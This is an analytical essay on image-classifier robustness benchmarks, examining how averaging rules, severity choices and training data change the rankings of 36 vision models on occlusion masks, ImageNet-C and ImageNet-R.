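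SigLIP 2 is more accurate than SigLIP in the published results but clearly less accurate in this comparison. One possible cause is how the class names were prepared, since SigLIP 2 was trained on lowercased text and may do worse on text with capitals. The lower accuracy could raise or lower the ASR. The photographs that SigLIP2-SO400 still classified correctly were probably easier than average, which would lower its ASR. But if its text embeddings were poor, many of its correct answers may have had only a narrow margin, and an alteration could change them more easily.

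Relative and absolute measures had already given conflicting rankings in the paper that introduced ImageNet-R. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 that had gone through adversarial training, which uses images that an algorithm has slightly changed to mislead the network. Of the ten networks they compared, it had the smallest gap in error rate between photographs and renditions, 43.5 percentage points against 56.0 for an ordinary ResNet-50, but also the highest error rate on renditions, 68.6%. The gap was small mainly because the network's error rate on photographs was 25.1%, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

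The approximated ASR is less misleading here than the gap in points, but it is still a poor guide to choosing a network for classifying art. The adversarially trained network has a lower ASR than the ordinary one (58.1% against 60.8%), yet it classifies fewer of the renditions correctly (31.4% against 36.1%).

### Masks are not intrinsically harder

The circle and polygon masks have mean ASRs of 49.0% and 45.2%, compared with 26.2% for ImageNet-C and 27.1% for ImageNet-R. These averages depend mostly on how strong the testers made each alteration, so they don't show that models handle see-through masks worse than noise or paintings.

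| Strength, from weakest to strongest | Mean ASR over 36 models, % |
|---|---|
| Circle masks at opacity 50, 80, 110 and 140 | 19.8, 39.1, 59.6, 77.7 |
| ImageNet-C at severity 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 9.7, 17.1, 23.6, 33.7, 46.8 |

ImageNet-C at severity 5, at 46.8%, does more damage than the average polygon mask. Circles at opacity 50 do less damage than ImageNet-C at its middle severity. If Zimmerli and colleagues had left out opacity 140 and tested ImageNet-C only at severities 4 and 5, circles would average 39.5% and ImageNet-C 40.3%. The approximation makes ImageNet-C look a few points easier than it is, but the choice of strengths has a much larger effect.

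The average ASR for the polygon masks also depends on which masks are included. Mean ASR ranges from 17.9% for triangles at opacity 64 to 75.5% for the seven-by-seven grid of hexagons at opacity 128, and five of the seven masks use the higher opacity. A different selection could have produced almost any average between those two values.

Not all models fail more often on masks than on ImageNet-C. Swinv2-L, a large supervised transformer, has an average attack success rate of 9.5% under circle masks and 16.4% on ImageNet-C.

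A fairer comparison would make all the alterations equally strong to human viewers. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* offers one way to do this for computed corruptions. It scores each picture from 0 (unchanged) to 1 (all visual information distorted) with a formula for perceived image quality, then averages a model's accuracy evenly over that range. The study found that ImageNet-C's five preset levels leave much of the range uncovered. A preset's effect also depends on the photograph, since the same increase in brightness makes an object easier to see in a dark photograph but harder to see in a bright one.

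That study also collected answers from 7,718 people, so its scale has some connection to human vision. But its formula needs the original of every altered picture, so it can't place ImageNet-R on the same scale.

Models also choose among all 1,000 classes in the mask test, but only 200 on ImageNet-R. ResNet50's accuracy on clean images is 80.0% with 1,000 classes and 93.8% with 200.

### How the averaging rule decides third place

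Zimmerli and colleagues give each model one score by averaging its attack success rate (ASR) within each category and then across the six categories. DINOv2-G has the lowest ASR at 10.3%, followed by DINOv2-L at 12.6%, SigLIP2-SO400 at 15.6% and Swinv2-L at 16.8%.

The "Overall" column in one of the paper's results tables gives different numbers, which match an average over five categories, without ImageNet-R. In that column, Swinv2-L has 14.2% and SigLIP2-SO400 has 17.9%, so the order is reversed and the gap is three times as wide. Scores from this column aren't comparable with those in the text because they don't measure the same thing.

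Both versions are valid, and other rules are just as easy to defend. Two of the six categories are masks, so masks make up a third of the score. Merging those two categories would treat masks as a single kind of alteration, and averaging all 24 alterations directly would give every test equal weight.

| Averaging rule | SigLIP2-SO400, % | Swinv2-L, % |
|---|---|---|
| Six categories, equal weight | 15.6 | 16.8 |
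| Five categories, without ImageNet-R | 17.9 | 14.2 |
| Five categories, with both kinds of mask merged | 13.0 | 17.5 |
| All 24 alterations, equal weight | 17.8 | 14.8 |

The two models have almost the same score on ImageNet-C, 16.7% and 16.4%, but Swinv2-L leads by 26 points on circles, and SigLIP2-SO400 leads by nearly as much on ImageNet-R. Which lead counts for more depends on the averaging rule. DINOv2-G ranks first under all four rules.

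Equal weights don't give the categories equal influence either. The models' ASRs under circles have a standard deviation of about 19 points, compared with 4 for the colour changes, so the colour changes barely affect the ranking. Hendrycks and Dietterich dealt with a similar problem by dividing each corruption's errors by AlexNet's. Hesse and colleagues measure how many standard deviations each model is from the average on each quality, and their combined score lets users choose the weights. Measuring the six categories here in standard deviations puts SigLIP2-SO400 ahead again, at 1.0 standard deviations better than average, compared with 0.9 for Swinv2-L.

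Including ImageNet-R also affects the paper's comparison of training methods. With all six categories, the image-text models have the lowest average ASR (27.9%), followed by the self-supervised models (28.4%) and the supervised ones (34.3%). Without ImageNet-R, the self-supervised models have the lowest average, at 27.4%, and the image-text models, at 31.2%, are only a point better than the supervised ones. The image-text models rank first only because of their results on paintings, sketches and other renditions, which their web training data is likely to contain. Zimmerli and colleagues consider the effect of the training method limited, because scores vary widely within each group.

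### Trends with data and model size

The researchers also fitted lines to the six-category ASR to see whether larger training sets or larger models go with better robustness. Write $D$ for the number of training images and $M$ for the number of parameters. Taken separately, the fits are

$$\text{ASR} = 55.53 - 3.16\log_{10} D$$

$$\text{ASR} = 141.18 - 13.39\log_{10} M$$

so a model with ten times the data has an ASR about 3.2 points lower on average, and one with ten times the parameters about 13.4 points lower. But larger models usually get more data, and the two sizes have a correlation of 0.59 in this collection. A joint fit gives

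$$\text{ASR} = 137.67 - 0.46\log_{10} D - 12.53\log_{10} M$$

and the effect of data almost disappears. The three equations together imply that models with ten times the data had, on average, about 1.6 times as many parameters. This difference in size alone accounts for about 2.7 of the 3.2 points.

The DINOv2 family shows the effect of model size most clearly, since all four models learned from the same 142 million images. Their ASRs fall from 32.6% for the smallest to 10.3% for the largest, which has 50 times as many parameters. This drop of about 13 points per tenfold increase in parameters is very close to the general trend. The trend for training-set size predicts the same ASR of 29.8% for all four models, so it is a poor guide to the ASR of a single model.

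The parameter counts are inconsistent because those for SigLIP 2 include the text encoder, which does not process the altered image. The study lists 375 million parameters for the smaller SigLIP 2 model and 203 million for its SigLIP counterpart. According to Tschannen and colleagues, SigLIP 2 kept SigLIP's architecture, and its image encoder at this size has 86 million parameters. The size trend would therefore predict a 3.6-point difference between the two models from their text encoders alone. The listed sizes of the CLIP models suggest that their text encoders were counted too, so the problem probably affects all sixteen image-text models.

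Comparisons between models of the same design suggest that more training data helps, so the joint fit shouldn't be read as evidence that it doesn't. CLIP-ViT-L-14 has an ASR of 27.1% when trained on 400 million MetaCLIP images and 24.3% when trained on 2.5 billion. For BEiTv2, additional training on the 14 million images of the full ImageNet collection lowered the ASR from 25.4% to 20.1%. Hesse and colleagues made similar comparisons with more models and found that training on the larger ImageNet collection improved most of the qualities they measured, including robustness to ImageNet-C's corruptions.

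These results are compatible with the joint fit if image sources and selection vary so much between model families that the number of images is a poor basis for comparing them. Zimmerli and colleagues make a similar argument, attributing DINOv2's success to careful selection of its training images. In support, they fitted separate lines for models trained on web-crawled data and for the rest. The slopes are nearly the same, but the web-crawled line is 6 to 7 points higher (worse) at any given amount of data.

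That comparison is weak evidence for the importance of selection, because the two groups of training sets don't overlap in size. The ImageNet-based sets have at most 14 million images, and the large web collections have at least 400 million. DINOv2's set has 142 million, so the groups don't overlap whichever one it belongs to. The 6 to 7 points therefore come from extending at least one of the lines to sizes at which nobody tested a model of that kind.

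## Models that change places between the suites

Swinv2-L makes fewer mistakes under circle masks than any of the other 35 models that Zimmerli and colleagues tested, but twenty of those models do better on renditions. SigLIP2-SO400 is the best of all on renditions and only ninth under circles. The table gives the ASRs of four models in per cent, with each model's place among the 36 in brackets. (SigLIP-B is the smaller of the two first-generation SigLIP models.)

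| Model | Circle masks | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinv2-L | 9.5 (1st) | 16.4 (5th) | 29.7 (21st) |
| DINOv2-G | 13.4 (2nd) | 9.6 (1st) | 17.9 (15th) |
| SigLIP2-SO400 | 35.9 (9th) | 16.7 (6th) | 4.0 (1st) |
| SigLIP-B | 44.3 (13th) | 37.5 (joint 31st) | 8.0 (6th) |

The approximated ASR is about 3 points too low on average, an error far too small to cause these changes in rank. Swinv2-L would need an ImageNet-R score almost 13 points lower to enter the top fourteen.

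### Rank correlations between the suites

Spearman's rank correlation shows whether such reversals are typical or just a few odd cases. It uses only the models' places. Write $n$ for the number of models and $d_i$ for the difference between model $i$'s places on two suites:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Ranked only against each other, the four models above come in the order Swinv2-L, DINOv2-G, SigLIP2-SO400, SigLIP-B under circle masks. On ImageNet-C the first two swap, so the rank differences from the circle order are 1, 1, 0 and 0, their squares add up to 2, and $\rho$ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. On ImageNet-R the order is SigLIP2-SO400, SigLIP-B, DINOv2-G, Swinv2-L, so the differences from the circle order are 3, 1, 2 and 2, their squares add up to 18, and $\rho$ is −0.8.

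Four hand-picked models are weak evidence, so the next table applies the formula to the average scores that Zimmerli and colleagues published for all their models. Tied models share the average of their places. The last two columns split the models by training data. One covers the 17 models trained on images and text (the CLIP and SigLIP models plus PaliGemma, which the study lists as self-supervised), and the other covers the remaining 19.

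| Suites compared | All 36 models | 19 without image-text training | 17 with image-text training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle masks and ImageNet-C | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Polygon masks and ImageNet-C | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Circle masks and ImageNet-R | 0.36 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Polygon masks and ImageNet-R | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.76 |

Across all the models, the geometric masks and ImageNet-C give very similar rankings, while ImageNet-R gives a quite different one. Within each group of models, however, ImageNet-R's ranking is largely consistent with those of the other suites. For the 19 models without image-text training, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R give almost the same ranking.

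The lower correlation of 0.76 for the image-text models is due in large part to SigLIP-B, which ties for second-last in its group on ImageNet-C and comes sixth on ImageNet-R. Without it, the correlation is 0.86. The second decimal of these correlations means very little because the groups are small and each contains several models from the same family.

### How two orderly groups give a correlation of 0.24

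Six models, chosen to make the pattern easy to see, show how this happens.

| Model | Image-text training | ImageNet-C, ASR (place) | ImageNet-R, ASR (place) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT-L | No | 12.8 (1) | 26.3 (4) |
| CLIP-EVA02-L-14 | Yes | 15.4 (2) | 6.3 (1) |
| ConvNeXt-L | No | 19.9 (3) | 32.6 (5) |
| CLIP-ViT-H-14 | Yes | 20.3 (4) | 6.9 (2) |
| ViT-B-16-224 | No | 25.1 (5) | 50.2 (6) |
| CLIP-ViT-L-14 (MetaCLIP, 400 million images) | Yes | 28.9 (6) | 9.5 (3) |

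Within each group of three, the models rank in the same order on both suites, so $\rho$ is exactly 1. The two groups alternate in the ImageNet-C ranking, but all the image-text models come first on ImageNet-R because their ASRs there are lower by a large and fairly steady amount. Across all six models, the squared rank differences add up to 28, and $\rho$ drops to 0.2.

The same pattern holds across the full collection. On ImageNet-C, the image-text models have an average ASR of 27.8% and the others 24.8%. On ImageNet-R, the image-text models average 11.7% and the others 40.9%, and image-text models take the first fourteen places.

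The correlation can be split into a part from inside the groups and a part from the distance between them. The image-text models have an average place of 21.5 on ImageNet-C, against 15.8 for the other models. On ImageNet-R the averages are 9.4 and 26.6. With 17/36 and 19/36 as the two groups' shares, and $(n^2-1)/12$ as the variance of the places, the part from the distance between the groups is

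$$\frac{\frac{17}{36}\cdot\frac{19}{36}\,(21.5-15.8)(9.4-26.6)}{(36^2-1)/12} \approx -0.22$$

Agreement within the groups contributes about +0.46, which brings the total to 0.24. The order within each group is quite consistent, but this contribution is still well below 1 because each group fills only about half of the ImageNet-R table, so much of the variation in rank is between the groups.

The figure of 0.24 therefore doesn't show that tolerance of noise and blur is unrelated to recognising art. One can learn a good deal from ImageNet-C about how two supervised networks rank on ImageNet-R, but not about how a CLIP model and a DINOv2 model do, because that ranking depends mostly on the gap between the groups.

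The groups differ in their training images, in captions, in how the models turn features into class names, and to some extent in size, design and input resolution. Any of these differences could contribute to the distance between them.

### Models of the same size, design and resolution

Six of the 36 models have "B-16-224" in their names. B means "base", a standard size of vision transformer, 16 is the width of each image patch in pixels, and 224 is the width of the input in pixels. Comparing only these six models removes most of the differences in size, architecture and resolution.

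| Model | Circle masks | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 45.7 | 25.1 | 50.2 |
| BEiT-B | 45.7 | 18.9 | 36.6 |
| BEiTv2-B, fine-tuned on 1.2 million images | 30.9 | 19.6 | 35.2 |
| BEiTv2-B, fine-tuned on 14 million images first | 24.4 | 16.8 | 30.8 |
| SigLIP-B | 44.3 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| SigLIP2-B | 49.4 | 32.5 | 8.8 |

The two SigLIP models are the worst of the six on ImageNet-C and the best on ImageNet-R, where they lead by at least 22 points. The reversal is as strong among these six as in the full collection, so size, broad architecture and resolution can't be its main cause.

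A larger model can also be less robust than a smaller one from another family. DINOv2-G has about 13 times as many parameters as SigLIP-B's image encoder, but its ASR on ImageNet-R is more than twice as high. Size does matter within a family: from the smallest DINOv2 model to the largest, ASR falls from 28.3% to 9.6% on ImageNet-C and from 40.7% to 17.9% on ImageNet-R.

In another test of architecture, Siméoni and colleagues trained convolutional networks called ConvNeXts to imitate the largest DINOv3 model, and compared them with ordinary ConvNeXts trained on ImageNet labels. With images 256 pixels wide, the two large versions were about equally accurate on ordinary photographs (88.9% and 89.6%, using corrected ImageNet labels). On ImageNet-R, the DINOv3 version classified 81.3% correctly and the ordinary one 58.4%, a gap of 23 points between two networks of the same design.

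At 512 pixels, the ordinary supervised network's ImageNet-R accuracy fell by more than ten points to 46.6%, evidently because the images were much larger than its usual input. The DINOv3 version's accuracy rose slightly to 82.4%. Zimmerli and colleagues ran each model with its standard preprocessing, which should avoid the worst of this effect, but their 36 models still don't all use the same input size.

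None of this explains why Swinv2-L does so well under circle masks. ConvNeXt-L has the same number of parameters and the same reported amount of training data, but its ASR under circles is 31.8%, compared with 9.5% for Swinv2-L. The architecture, details of the training recipe, or both could be responsible, and the study has no experiment that separates them.

### Zero-shot classification or a trained layer

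Sixteen of the 17 image-text models classified images zero-shot. The 19 other models used a classification layer trained on ImageNet photographs, which may suit photographs better than paintings. If this were the whole explanation, the reversal should disappear when every model has the same kind of layer.

*DINOv2* (2023), the paper that introduced the DINOv2 model family, reports tests in which a linear layer was trained on ImageNet on top of each frozen encoder. OpenCLIP is an open reproduction of CLIP, and iBOT is an earlier self-supervised method.

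| Encoder | Training images | ImageNet-R, % correct | ImageNet-C, error score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-G | 2 billion, with captions | 87.8 | 45.3 |
| DINOv2-g | 142 million | 78.8 | 28.2 |
| iBOT ViT-L | ImageNet's full collection | 51.0 | 43.9 |

OpenCLIP beats DINOv2 by 9 points on renditions and loses by 17 on corruptions. Its comparison with iBOT is more striking still. The two have nearly the same ImageNet-C score, and OpenCLIP is 37 points ahead on ImageNet-R. (OpenCLIP's encoder is also much larger, which probably accounts for some of the lead.)

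The classification step seems to matter, though. Siméoni and colleagues report ImageNet-R accuracy for several large (ViT-L) encoders both with a trained layer and zero-shot.

| Encoder | Trained layer, % correct | Zero-shot, % correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 79.1 | 88.8 | 9.7 |
| DINOv3 | 88.1 | 93.0 | 4.9 |
| Perception Encoder | 87.7 | 95.2 | 7.5 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.2 | 95.7 | 6.5 |

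Zero-shot classification scored 5 to 10 points higher than a trained layer each time, even though a trained layer usually does better on ordinary photographs. This difference accounts for a large share of the gap between DINOv2-L and the image-text models. Zimmerli and colleagues measured DINOv2-L's ASR on ImageNet-R at 19.4%. If its accuracy were 88.8% on the renditions and no higher on the photographs than the 97.2% in their test, its ASR would be below 9%, in line with CLIP models of similar size.

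But the two columns also differ in input size, and a DINO model can't do zero-shot classification by itself. Researchers had to train a matching text encoder and two extra image-side layers on captioned images. Those images may well include paintings, so the DINOv2 row may reflect extra exposure to renditions as well as the change of classifier. The SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder rows don't have that problem, so 6 or 7 points is the more believable estimate.

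PaliGemma should allow a direct check, since it is the only image-text model among the 36 with a trained layer. *PaliGemma* (2024) describes the model as combining the 400-million-parameter SigLIP encoder with Gemma, a language model. *CM1* (2025), a paper on extracting information from documents, names the encoder as SigLIP-So400m. PaliGemma therefore starts from the same encoder as SigLIP-SO400, which the study tested zero-shot.

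| Model | Circle masks | Polygon masks | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma, trained layer | 66.7 | 51.1 | 32.2 | 15.1 |
| SigLIP-SO400, zero-shot | 40.4 | 23.2 | 23.8 | 5.1 |

PaliGemma is 10 points worse on ImageNet-R, about what we would expect from the other encoders. But it is also worse everywhere else, including by 26 points under circle masks. A layer that only relied too much on the look of photographs might also hurt performance under masks, but it would be odd for the drop to be largest there.

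Other differences probably contribute. PaliGemma's developers trained the encoder and the language model together after joining them, which may have changed the encoder. Zimmerli and colleagues don't say which version of PaliGemma they used, so its input size is unknown. *PaliGemma 2* (2024) lists 224, 448 and 896 pixels for the PaliGemma family, while SigLIP-SO400 received images 384 pixels wide. It is also unclear whether they took the features from the image encoder or from later in the network. Ten points is therefore an uncertain estimate of how much the trained layer lowers the score, and it is more likely too high than too low.

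Even so, PaliGemma has a lower ASR on ImageNet-R than any of the 19 models without image-text training, although 15 of them do better than it on ImageNet-C. An image-text model with a trained layer can evidently still do unusually well on renditions.

### Renditions, captions and the choice of web images

Exposure to renditions in training is the best-supported explanation for most of the gap between the groups. The strongest evidence is the 2024 experiment described earlier, in which CLIP lost almost half of its accuracy on renditions when its training data contained almost none. The 36 models provide weaker evidence because nobody varied one factor at a time, but they and some newer models help rule out alternatives.

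Models can reach high accuracy on ImageNet-R without training on captions. DINOv3 learned from about 1.7 billion images without any text and, with a trained classification layer, classifies 91.1% of ImageNet-R correctly. The best image-text models in the same comparison, Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2, both get 92.2%. Siméoni and colleagues also quote 94.3% for ViT-22B, a very large network that learned from class labels on 3 to 4 billion images, although the test procedure was slightly different. All three kinds of training used billions of images and reached about the same accuracy.

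Training on many web images isn't enough either. Web-DINO, a self-supervised model about as large as DINOv3 and trained on web images, gets only 75.6%. Either its training images are less useful here or its training method is less effective.

The DINOv2 models fall between the groups, which fits partial exposure to renditions. DINOv2-S has an ASR of 40.7% on ImageNet-R, compared with 52.7% for ViT-B-32-384, which does slightly better on ImageNet-C. DINOv2-B has a smaller advantage, around 3 to 7 points, over models with similar ImageNet-C scores. Web images make up a large part of DINOv2's training set, so it may well contain more art than ImageNet does, but confirming this would require counting the renditions in it.

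One result does not fit well with the simplest version of the exposure explanation. *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024) introduced Proteus, a method for training a new network to imitate an existing one using only the 1.2 million ImageNet training images. A large Proteus network trained to imitate DINOv2-g reached 73.9% on ImageNet-R, against 74.6% for DINOv2's own network of that size. On ImageNet-C, where lower scores are better, the Proteus network did slightly better, with 29.9 against 31.4.

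The Proteus network was trained on almost no renditions, yet it nearly matched a model whose training set was over a hundred times larger. It learned from DINOv2's outputs, which depend on all the data DINOv2 was trained on. Plausibly, DINOv2's representation of an ordinary photograph reflects what it learned from other kinds of images, and a second network can pick this up without being trained on them. A network with few renditions in its own training data can therefore benefit from renditions indirectly, so counting those images doesn't fully measure its exposure.

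Zimmerli and colleagues compared four zero-shot CLIP-type models of the ViT-L-14 size to see what effect the choice of web images has when everything else stays roughly fixed.

| Training data | Images, billions | Circle masks | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP, smaller set | 0.4 | 53.3 | 28.9 | 9.5 |
| MetaCLIP, full set | 2.5 | 46.7 | 24.9 | 8.3 |
| DFN-2B | 2 | 50.4 | 22.0 | 9.0 |
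| LAION and COYO (EVA02 model) | 2 | 37.8 | 15.4 | 6.3 |

Zimmerli and colleagues noticed that the four scores on ImageNet-R are close together, and suggest that artistic changes test basic visual abilities that depend little on the training data, though they add that all four datasets are large. Their explanation is doubtful because all four datasets come from the web and probably contain plenty of renditions, so the comparison can't show what happens without them. The scores are also close together partly because they are small. The worst ASR is 1.5 times the best on ImageNet-R, 1.4 times on circle masks and 1.9 times on ImageNet-C, so in relative terms ImageNet-R separates the four models about as well as circle masks do.

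Across the four models, changing the web dataset shifts an image-text model's result on ImageNet-R by about 3 points. The gap to models without image-text training is far larger. The closest of those in size are ViT-L-16-384 at 42.6%, BEiT-L at 26.3% and DINOv2-L at 19.4%.

The choice of training dataset can also change which model ranks higher. The DFN-2B model beats the full MetaCLIP model by 2.9 points on ImageNet-C but trails it by 3.7 points under circle masks. DFN-2B's makers filtered the dataset for quality, and Zimmerli and colleagues suspect that the filter removed pictures of partly hidden objects. Nobody has checked this, although counting such pictures before and after filtering would be a fairly simple test. The EVA02 model leads on every suite, but its design and training recipe differ somewhat from those of the other three models, so its lead may not come from its data.

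Among the 36 models, image-text training nearly always comes with web images, captions and zero-shot classification, so their effects are hard to separate. A clean test would train one network design on the same web images, with and without captions and with and without renditions, and use the same kind of classification layer each time. Based on the existing evidence, the classification step might account for 5 to 10 points of the 29-point difference between the groups' average ASRs on ImageNet-R, and the training images for most of the rest.

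The image-text models' weakness on ImageNet-C is less well understood. It remains when the classifier is changed, as the OpenCLIP result shows. Zimmerli and colleagues argue that noise, blur and simulated weather are rare in training images of any kind. That would explain why web data doesn't help much, but not why SigLIP-B does so much worse than BEiT-B. Data augmentation is one possible explanation, since supervised and self-supervised models are usually trained on heavily altered images and image-text models often aren't.

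### An earlier test with 204 models

Taori, Dave and colleagues tested many models on both computed and naturally occurring changes before Zimmerli and colleagues did. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), they evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions to find out whether robustness to computed changes, such as noise, predicts robustness to natural ones, such as a new set of unmodified photographs.

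They argued that a comparison has to allow for clean accuracy first. For 78 ordinary models, they plotted accuracy on the standard test set against accuracy on the changed one and fitted a line (after stretching both axes so that the trend was straight). Write $\beta(x)$ for the accuracy on the changed set that this line predicts for a model with standard accuracy $x$. A model $f$ with accuracies $\text{acc}_1$ and $\text{acc}_2$ on the two sets then has an effective robustness of

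$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

(This $\rho$ is unrelated to Spearman's.) If ordinary models with 80% standard accuracy usually get 68% on the changed set, a model with the same standard accuracy that gets 71% has an effective robustness of 3 points. Since a method could raise this number while making the model worse on both sets, Taori and colleagues also defined relative robustness, the change in $\text{acc}_2$ that a method brings.

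Taori and colleagues' main natural test was ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that several of them had collected earlier by repeating ImageNet's procedure. Among the non-standard models, effective robustness to image corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For effective robustness to adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. They concluded that robustness to synthetic changes often transfers little or not at all to natural ones.

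The paper's 0.24 matches the 0.24 in the table of rank correlations above only by coincidence. It is an ordinary (Pearson) correlation between scores adjusted for accuracy, it covers different models, and ImageNetV2 contains photographs, not art.

The adjustment for accuracy is relevant to the newer results too. For the 19 models without image-text training, clean accuracy has a rank correlation of 0.932 with robustness on ImageNet-C and 0.912 with robustness on ImageNet-R. Much of the near-perfect agreement between the two suites, 0.956 before rounding, may therefore just reflect that better models are better at everything. A partial correlation removes the share that clean accuracy can explain:

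$$\frac{0.956 - 0.932 \times 0.912}{\sqrt{(1-0.932^2)(1-0.912^2)}} \approx 0.71$$

So ImageNet-C still carries information about ImageNet-R beyond clean accuracy, at least in this small group, but less than the raw figure suggests.

Data augmentation and adversarial training also helped more on ImageNet-R than on the photographs. In an additional analysis, Taori and colleagues found an effective robustness of 11.2 points for the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix. One adversarially trained network reached 22.7 points, with a relative robustness of 5.7, so it classified more renditions correctly than its ordinarily trained counterpart. Their pessimistic conclusion therefore applies more to new photographs and video frames than to art.

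The best results on ImageNet-R, up to 29.1 points, came from models with extra training data, though not all such models benefited. On ImageNetV2, a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million Google images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points, or practically none. Taori and colleagues also trained networks on random fractions of ImageNet, as small as one thirty-second. Using fewer images changed accuracy a lot without much changing effective robustness on ImageNetV2. This agrees with the evidence from the 36 models that the content of the extra images matters more than their number.

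### The reversal in newer encoders

Zimmerli and colleagues' collection doesn't include DINOv3 or Perception Encoder, both from 2025. Siméoni and colleagues compared these two and seven other encoders, each with a linear layer trained on ImageNet. They adjusted the input size so that every model had about the same number of patches.

| Encoder | Trained with text | ImageNet-C, error score (place) | ImageNet-R, % correct (place) |
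|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | No | 19.6 (1) | 91.1 (3) |
| Perception Encoder | Yes | 22.7 (2) | 92.2 (joint 1) |
| DINOv2 | No | 24.1 (3) | 81.1 (7) |
| AM-RADIOv2.5 | Partly | 27.1 (4) | 83.8 (5) |
| AIMv2 | Yes | 29.5 (5) | 82.3 (6) |
| SigLIP 2 | Yes | 30.0 (6) | 92.2 (joint 1) |
| Web-DINO | No | 31.2 (7) | 75.6 (8) |
| EVA-CLIP | Yes | 33.0 (8) | 85.2 (4) |
| Franca | No | 40.0 (9) | 67.6 (9) |

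(AM-RADIO learned by imitating several other models, among them both DINOv2 and CLIP.)

The rank correlation between the two suites is about 0.50 for the nine encoders, higher than the 0.24 for the 36 models, but nine encoders are too few to draw a firm conclusion from the difference. Some models still change places between the suites. SigLIP 2 beats DINOv2 by 11 points on ImageNet-R but scores clearly worse on ImageNet-C. EVA-CLIP, with 18 billion parameters, ranks second-last on ImageNet-C and fourth on ImageNet-R.

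DINOv3 and Perception Encoder are close to the top on both suites, so there seems to be no unavoidable trade-off between handling corruptions and recognising art. The DINOv3 model here has 6.7 billion parameters, and DINOv3's position on ImageNet-R depends on model size. Among base-sized encoders, SigLIP 2 leads DINOv3 by 80.6% to 76.7%. Among large ones, with about 300 million parameters, the lead narrows to 89.2% against 88.1%.

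Image-text training doesn't guarantee a lead among smaller models either. The base-sized Perception Encoder gets 68.4% on ImageNet-R with a trained layer, the same as the base-sized DINOv2. The rule of thumb that image-text models do better on art holds for most of the 36 models, but it fails for some encoders released in 2025 when they are tested with a trained layer on top.

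## Rankings that change with severity or pattern inside one suite

Two CLIP models with the same ViT-L-14 architecture, one trained on DFN-2B and the other on the full MetaCLIP dataset, swap ranks under circle masks as the circles become more opaque. The table gives their ASRs from Zimmerli and colleagues' test in per cent, with the difference in percentage points.

| Opacity of the circles | DFN-2B | MetaCLIP, full set | Difference |
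|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15.0 | 18.8 | −3.8 |
| 80 | 35.5 | 35.3 | +0.2 |
| 110 | 63.2 | 55.6 | +7.6 |
| 140 | 87.7 | 77.3 | +10.4 |

The reversal also appears in plain accuracy, although the DFN-2B model starts out more accurate (78.9% against 74.2% on unmasked photographs). At opacity 50 it still gets about 67% of all the pictures right, compared with 60% for the MetaCLIP model. At opacity 140 it gets 10% right, compared with 17%. (These figures ignore pictures that become correct only under the mask.)

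Averaged over the four opacities, the MetaCLIP model comes out ahead, but that result depends on which opacities the testers chose. Write $d_k$ for the difference in ASR at level $k$ and $w_k$ for the weight of that level in the average. The difference between the two averages is

$$\bar{d} = \sum_k w_k d_k$$

A model that leads at every level also leads under any choice of weights. Here the sign of $d_k$ changes with opacity, so the overall leader depends on the weights. The DFN-2B model would lead by 1.8 points if only opacities 50 and 80 were counted, but trail by 9 if only 110 and 140 were.

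Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, studied the same problem for tiny, worst-case changes. They proved that for any two separate sets of strengths, one can construct data and two classifiers so that one classifier is more robust at every strength in the first set and the other at every strength in the second. They found a similar reversal in real networks on CIFAR-10. Of four networks trained for robustness in different ways, the one with standard adversarial training had the lowest error (38%) when the attacker could shift each colour value by one level out of 255, but the highest (92%) when the attacker could shift it by eight. Of the 22 recent papers they checked, 12 reported only a single strength.

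The order of Zimmerli and colleagues' 36 models is fairly stable, with a rank correlation of 0.88 between the ASRs at opacity 50 and opacity 140. Some models still move a long way. For example, OpenAI's ViT-L-14 climbs from 28th to 14th, and CLIP-ViT-H-14 drops from joint 10th to 22nd. First place also changes, as DINOv2-G beats Swinv2-L at opacities 50 and 80, by 2.1 and 0.8 points, but loses to it at 140 by 26.6% to 12.2%. Swinv2-L's lead on circle masks comes from the two heavier levels.

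Rankings also change with severity on ImageNet-C. The full MetaCLIP model and ViT-B-16-224 nearly tie on average, but ViT-B-16-224 has the lower approximated ASR at severities 1 to 3 and the higher one at 4 and 5. Zaigrajew and colleagues leave severity 5 out of their own tests because the damage often hides the object. Excluding it here would put ViT-B-16-224 ahead, with an average approximated ASR of 18.8% against MetaCLIP's 19.8%.

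More severity levels would help only if they covered the range of damage that people can see. For the nine ImageNet-C corruptions in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, the five severities cover between 33% and 59% of that range. The Gaussian noise images almost entirely miss the milder half of the range. Of two ResNet-50 networks trained on stylised images, one did better on the ImageNet-C noise images, and the other did better when the test covered the full range.

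### Masks that almost every weak model fails

An ASR cannot exceed 100%, so a very strong mask pushes all the weak models towards the same score.

| Model | Opacity 50 | 80 | 110 | 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv1 | 30.1 | 66.4 | 92.2 | 98.9 |
| ResNet50 | 40.5 | 83.7 | 97.7 | 99.6 |
| YOLO | 50.4 | 90.8 | 98.9 | 99.7 |
| ViT-MAE | 68.5 | 94.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |

The spread among these four models shrinks from 38 points at opacity 50 to less than one point at opacity 140. At 140, ResNet50 keeps about 160 of its 40,000 correct answers, and ViT-MAE keeps about 105 of its 26,000. A ranking based on so few correct answers reveals little about how well either model recognizes images covered by circles.

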